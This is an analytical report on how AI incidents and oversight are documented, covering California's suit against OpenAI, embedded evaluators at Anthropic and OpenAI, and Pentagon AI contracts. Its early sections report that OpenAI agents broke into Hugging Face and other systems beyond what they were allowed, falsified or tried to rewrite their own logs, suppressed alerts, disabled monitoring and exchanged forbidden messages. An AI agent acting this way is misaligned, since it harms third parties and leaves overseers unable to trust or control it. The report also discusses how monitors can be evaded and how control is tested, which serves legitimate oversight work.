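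The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. Both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues reported that agents tried to rewrite their past records, and neither found that the agents had succeeded. But in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, Wijk and colleagues also found entries that were false from the start, showing one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI may have meant only the rewriting of past records, or its monitors may use a different log. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so neither document resolves the discrepancy.

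The number of credentials matters much less, and the two sides may have counted different things. Still, the discrepancy shows that two long reports on the same event can disagree on a plain fact, even when the people who wrote them had talked to each other for weeks. With only one report, readers would not have known that the number was in question.

### California's lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states had already demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. The state accuses it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms a community.

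The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly built advanced models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out. OpenAI has described the attack and several of the missed warnings in its own report, so those are not in serious dispute.

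California says in its complaint that OpenAI itself acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents" in tests. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If the state has quoted the company correctly, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out some of the cases it knew about.

IBTimes UK stressed that the 80 were cases the company had reported, not separately confirmed attacks. Bonta's office nevertheless called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds more serious than a loss of control during a test. An agent that sent a forbidden message to another agent might count as out of control even if it never accessed anyone else's computer. Some cases were clearly more serious. The complaint includes access to non-public data on Australian government websites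 in June, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling the company out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep cooperating with the attorney general. Other developers have had incidents too, but that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own.

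California and OpenAI also disagree about how well the company has cooperated. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The public has not seen the correspondence, so it cannot judge who is right.

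A court could settle some of these points by compelling OpenAI to produce documents. For example, the state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials the next day. Hugging Face should have copies of those messages, so this point is easier to check than what OpenAI's managers understood in May.

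### Why a list of incidents is not a rate

A developer can only report the incidents it finds. This is the most important of several reasons why OpenAI's 80 cases and Anthropic's three don't show that OpenAI's agents are far more dangerous.

Suppose two developers each run a million agents. The first has 100 incidents and finds 80% of them, so it reports 80. The second has 400 incidents but finds only 5%, so it reports 20. An outsider who sees only the reports will think the first developer has the worse record, even though the second had four times as many incidents and missed nearly all of them.

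The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a developer cuts its incidents from 400 to 200 but improves its search to find 50% of them instead of 10%, its list grows from 40 to 100. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI, which reviewed millions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, using better methods for spotting this kind of behaviour. It had previously focused its monitoring more on internal coding than on the research workloads where the attack originated. A longer list this autumn could therefore reflect worse behaviour, a better search, or both.

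Outsiders also need to know what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one, or as about 700 if each agent counts separately. During the attack, agents also used an account on another company's service and a third party's computing environment, which could add two more victims.

The number of incidents also depends on how many runs a developer does and what kind they are. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved (0.93/0.22 divided by 0.07/0.78). A developer could have far more incidents than a rival only because it gave the same model more broken tasks.

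In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This may reassure customers, but it would also mean that a rate measured in public products is a poor guide to the rate in the company's internal tests, and vice versa.

A developer could estimate how many incidents its monitors miss by staging some in its own records and counting how many the monitors find. If they caught 20 of 50 staged incidents and 80 real ones, a rough estimate of the real total would be 200. This works only if the staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, which they may not be, because staff tend to invent the kinds they already know about. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.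 This is weaker evidence of what the monitoring would catch, because OpenAI improved it after studying that attack.

Two independent searches of the same records would also help estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose the developer finds 60 incidents, outsiders find 40, and 30 are on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the developer's incidents, so if they find half of all incidents, the total is about 80. If only 10 were on both lists, the estimate would be 240. These estimates are probably too low, because both searches are likely to find the conspicuous incidents and miss the quiet ones. The most serious incidents may be among the hardest to find. According to the complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

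Victims could provide a more independent list of incidents. If ten companies each detected an intrusion by an AI agent, an investigator could check how many of those intrusions the developer had found before anyone contacted it. OpenAI had not yet found the attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July.

Punishing companies for long lists of incidents gives them a reason to search less, and a duty to report only known incidents would not change that. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 cases as one violation each by both named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be only $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. To interpret a list, an outsider would need to know how many runs the developer searched, what the agents were doing in them, what counted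 as an incident, and how many staged incidents the search missed.

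## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The public first heard of the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face noticed it. Most problems inside an AI company have no outside victim to notice them, so outsiders need access to the company to find them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer and have access to its internal systems.

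Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the promise in an essay that also called for slower development of the most advanced models. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon also endorsed "editorial independence" for them. Both companies repeated the general idea in a White House accord at the end of the month. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or how they would report.

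In private, both companies wanted more control than their pledges suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have made concessions to some evaluators. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks, and that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

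Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, its power to redact a report comes close to a power to approve or reject it. A developer can also influence a report without deleting anything. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, although the investigators said their main conclusions survived.

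Still, the fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted its systems twice that year. They stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

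METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms apply only to the top of three tiers, where METR is the only evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the other two. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

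SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological chapters of Anthropic's risk reports, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Until then, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a harsh review. The outside reviewer of Anthropic's claims about weapons therefore has the weakest right to publish, even though these claims are harder for outsiders to check than most.

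Anthropic has also said that a good evaluator needs expertise (including the ability to notice when a model only pretends to be aligned), financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator in the lowest tier does not meet that standard.

The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed suggest that even narrow redaction categories can cover much of the evidence that matters. However, METR began that work in August, so older terms may have governed part of it.

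Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

### What METR wants to find out

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three assessments that developers could carry out with METR. The assessments concern the risk that people lose control of AI systems, so they would not test claims about biological or chemical weapons.

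The alignment assessment examines a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. Suppose a monitor catches a model cheating in 1,000 training runs, the developer penalises the model each time, and the monitor later catches only ten cases. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. A test of the finished model could easily fail to show which happened, so an assessor would want earlier versions of the model and records of what the developer rewarded and penalised. METR has said that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

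The control assessment examines whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without getting caught if they tried. Testers can investigate this even if the agents have behaved perfectly so far, by playing the part of a hostile agent and looking for gaps in the monitoring. In its third assessment, METR estimates how much AI speeds up the developer's own research, as it did at Anthropic.

On 14 October METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's announcement the next day met much of this proposal. OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement.

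### A three-week trial at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of internal agents. The two organisations made the exercise public on 22 October, and Reuters reported on it the same day. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them stayed on the premises. They found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors and restricts its agents.

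OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete. Both said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The claim would have been fairly easy to check, because the evaluators already knew how to exploit each weakness and could have tried again. It also covers only production safeguards, so it does not rule out unfixed weaknesses elsewhere. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The summary appeared 72 days after the exercise ended, and OpenAI had probably changed the system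 a good deal by then.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had such weaknesses. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, lists a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, in which one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni has said he also worked on the company's inquiry.

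Korbak's and Balesni's accounts link the dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

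OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

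Both sides could be telling much of the truth. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a rule it usually applies loosely against people who annoy it. An outsider would need the messages and the policy in force at the time to decide between these explanations. METR presumably has copies of any messages it exchanged with the employee, though a duty of confidentiality may prevent it from publishing them.

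The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It has not done so, and in November it announced a new arrangement with METR. They were also concerned about their former colleagues, who Balesni said were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni is not a neutral witness. But whatever the real reason for the firings, evaluators will learn less from staff who even suspect that a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired.

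### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued the company. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use, the part of a developer's work that published reports cover least.

**Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. They will assess four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and earlier versions of them, relevant training data, records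 of changes made during training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. It can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. METR can sample transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model from the run, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less expansive than what METR proposed. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI did not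 say how long either assessment will last, and its description does not cover METR's publication rights or interviews.

**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant those requests. Transluce will report its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Its staff can contact only researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent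 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, and Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so this rule could hide the kind of finding the public most needs. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it but is part of the organisation being examined.

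**Goodfire**, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer), will help monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them as the work progresses. Goodfire describes its access as "deep", but OpenAI's outline includes no end date, interview rules or redaction terms. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, because the work may make OpenAI's models safer but isn't designed to show the public whether they are.

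### Claims, and what employees say about them

Apollo's project comes closest to verification, because it starts from specific claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this claim, but confirming it is much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's agents did a million internal runs, and that Apollo checked 3,000 at random and would have recognised any attempt. If it found none, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, but there could still have been up to 1,000 attempts. Apollo could conclude much less if OpenAI chose which runs it checked.

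OpenAI employees could point Apollo to the runs that matter. But under its terms, Apollo may publish information from such conversations only if it can establish the finding independently or if OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that what the employee said is accurate. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

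An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the fact without asking anyone. If it has no logs, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account, and would be on record if the details later proved wrong. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn only that Apollo could not use some relevant testimony.

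The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken, repeat gossip or describe a system they don't work on, and an attested statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. But an evaluator could label the remark as one employee's unconfirmed account and let readers judge. Under Apollo's terms, the company can keep the substance of damaging testimony out of the report unless other evidence supports it, and testimony is most valuable on matters that leave few records, such as why a manager ignored an alert.

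Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If only a few people on the approved list know about the monitor, OpenAI can probably guess who talked. An employee can't easily avoid the list either. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who approaches them and isn't on the list. Employees who remember the October dismissals might say nothing.

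### The terms side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR controls its methods, criteria and conclusions | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Who may be interviewed | Staff can talk to METR as to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
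| Access to internal messages | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams; press accounts do not mention messages separately | None, according to an outside researcher |
| Who can block or redact | Anthropic cannot block METR but can redact in preset categories; it can block evaluators in the lowest tier | OpenAI can request redactions, withhold attestations, and keep Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models |
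| Whether evaluators may describe redactions | METR may describe and dispute them | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affect the conclusions |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic pays Faculty, part of Accenture | METR and Transluce take none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic chooses its evaluators; Accenture is a business partner | OpenAI chooses its assessors and approves Transluce's staff; it reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

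### Is this "employee-like access"?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read its internal Slack. An assessor with access to Slack could find problems that nobody thought to mention. For example, an assessor who searched it in June might have learned about the forbidden messages between agents that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May.

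Korbak, a dismissed employee, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly. Mother Jones made similar criticisms and disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The criticism doesn't depend on their word alone, because Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. This is a fair defence. A team with a precise question and the right data may learn more in six weeks than a team that explores the company without a clear question, and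 OpenAI invited the assessors voluntarily.

It does not show that OpenAI kept the pledge. Employee-level access can be defined without an industry standard, and Anthropic had arranged roughly that for six people about a month after Altman's promise. Under the narrower access, an assessor examines only agreed claims with agreed material, and so is unlikely to find a problem that OpenAI hasn't thought of. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment in early 2027 that has broader and deeper access. If its terms still exclude internal messages and unapproved staff, the pilot will be hard to describe as a step towards what Altman promised.

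The new OpenAI agreements have set terms but have not produced findings so far. METR's list of publications up to early November includes nothing from them, and Transluce was not due to start until December. On Anthropic, the list includes the two reviews of the August risk report but nothing yet on the break-ins by the company's models, which METR was investigating in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

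### Too few people, and who pays them

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that employee-level access also brings an employee's volume of documents, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up. His firm sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his point. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on the single question of Anthropic's research speed. At that rate, six people working full-time, without holidays or other work, could answer about eleven such questions in a year, while the company kept training new models.

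Apollo's plan looks more realistic. If all six people work full-time, Apollo will have roughly 100 person-weeks over four months, or about 26 for each of its four claims. METR needed close to that for one question at Anthropic, which suggests that scopes are narrow partly because teams are small. Transluce has six weeks, so its pilot can probably cover only a sample of OpenAI's tests.

A few organisations do most of this work. METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. An evaluator that has worked at several companies can recognise a practice that only one of them considers normal. But if METR's methods miss a problem, it may go unnoticed at all five companies. A rule against working at two developers at once would protect secrets, but it would also make comparisons harder and force a small organisation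 to hire separate teams.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is a lot for a non-profit, but the funding depends on donors staying interested. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. The obvious one is for developers to pay, but that carries the same risk of bias as when bond issuers pay rating agencies.

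Anthropic has already accepted this risk. In September it named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, but Faculty's parent company does. A harsh report could cost Accenture more than the fee for the assessment, though this doesn't mean Faculty will write a soft one.

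An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer to grant it access. NPR found that evaluators work under a lopsided balance of power and without uniform rules. METR has no fee to lose, but it cannot study OpenAI's training runs from outside, and a company that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is a partial safeguard, since outsiders could compare that list with the one for the larger assessment planned for 2027 and see whether critical findings had led OpenAI to grant less access.

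## US military contracts: the announcements and the released documents

The government also has a copy of any military contract a developer signs. For the agreements that American AI companies signed with the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026, outsiders can compare the announcements with two later sets of records: papers that a news site got by suing the government, and evidence from a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. These records show much of what the parties agreed, but little of what the military did with the models.

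### Four agreements worth up to $200 million

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) dates OpenAI's agreement to June, though accounts often date all four to July. The public descriptions were vague, giving the companies' names and the deals' potential cost but not what the companies had to deliver. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that modern threats called for modern technology. Google said it would help the department "address defense challenges" and use AI agents more widely. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* later compared the public descriptions with the contracts.

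The $200 million was a ceiling, and actual spending could be far lower. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (spring 2026), Poulson reported from procurement records that the Pentagon had committed about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, or 1% of the ceiling. It had committed $3.5 million to a little-noticed contract for OpenAI to train staff at US Cyber Command, its cyberwarfare branch.

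Such deals are hard to find because the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules and don't have to appear on the public site USAspending.gov. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, found only one Anthropic contract on that site, an $18,960 award from the State Department. The site did not list a Pentagon agreement with a ceiling about 10,000 times as large.

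Companies' public policies on military work are easier to track. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technology designed mainly to injure people. Outsiders could see both changes by comparing old and new versions of a public page.

A military customer may have different terms from a commercial one. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the separate usage policy that Anthropic applied to Pentagon work. By January 2026, that policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets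 without a human decision. Someone who read only the commercial policy would have thought Anthropic restricted the military more than it did.

### More than 400 pages

The Intercept published its findings in September 2026. It had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The site discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

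Under the 2025 agreements, the four companies promised prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could also give the companies test data, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google would also brief them on how America's adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants act out decisions in an imaginary crisis.

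This is closer to consulting than to selling software. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits companies say they place on military use. She notes that the contracts mention "autonomous systems", while Anthropic and OpenAI have since talked of firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The contracts show that the companies were more involved than their announcements suggested. But "autonomous systems" could mean supply drones as well as weapons, so the phrase alone does not prove that anyone crossed a red line.

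The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the Pentagon would avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest, and points out that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests. She is right if the Pentagon has no other source of forecasts, though a supplier's warnings are still better than none. The clause also entitled the Pentagon to developers' private views of the dangers of their unreleased models, which the public doesn't get.

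Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government removed their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A company's interests can therefore limit what the public sees even in documents the government releases.

The most revealing document is an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February 2026, which covers the Pentagon's classified networks. Under the contract, OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff to help them install and use the company's models, and may go to "warfighting support settings" such as the commands that run military operations. The government redacted the entire text of a section called "System Oversight". The heading shows that the parties agreed something about oversight, but outsiders can't tell whether the section gives OpenAI broad powers to monitor how its models are used or no such powers.

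The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. Readers can infer little about either company from this, because the government had not yet released the companies' contracts for classified networks.

### The papers about refusals

Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI say that these were drafts, that the government released them by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such provision.

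A draft is good evidence of what one side wanted at some point, but not of what both sides signed. The request is plausible because the Pentagon had an official policy of seeking models with fewer restrictions. The denial is also plausible, because companies often reject a customer's first wording. Both organisations that deny the clause have an interest in doing so. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from a contract with missing sections, but the judge in The Intercept's lawsuit could by reading the full contract in private.

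### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a memo on AI strategy. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits and prevents the supplier from adding its own restrictions. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes that the memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

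Anthropic had been resisting the same demand since the autumn of 2025, when it began talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI made it practical to analyse so many people's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out bulk collection of Americans' public information, including location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Collecting such data is legal, so an "any lawful use" clause would allow it.

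The Pentagon's position was that the military already obeys the law and that a private company should not add further restrictions. Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected mainly to the supplier's control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, told the court that Anthropic had said in a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its rules. A commander would have good reason to reject a term that required such a call in the middle of an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the arrangement, because a company that can grant exceptions to its rules has a kind of approval role.

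Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been close to a compromise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks, who said the Pentagon had offered terms that included some of Anthropic's wording. Anthropic thought the offer would still let the Pentagon set the limits aside when it considered this necessary.

### From ultimatum to designation

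On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let an enemy sabotage military systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the two threats imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

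At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, but the most exact is that Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and made it on 3 March, when he signed the formal determination. Tillipman, like many journalists, uses the earlier date. Michael's four-page justification is dated 2 March, and Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) treats the post, the notice and the determination as parts of one decision.

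The order of events matters for judging the official reasons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, including a former director of national intelligence, called that sequence "conclusion first and justification later". On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei an email about draft contract language, which the court also published, saying "I think we are very close here." Without the lawsuit, the public would probably never have seen either document.

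### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. News reports that Anthropic "won" or "lost" are often about different cases.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
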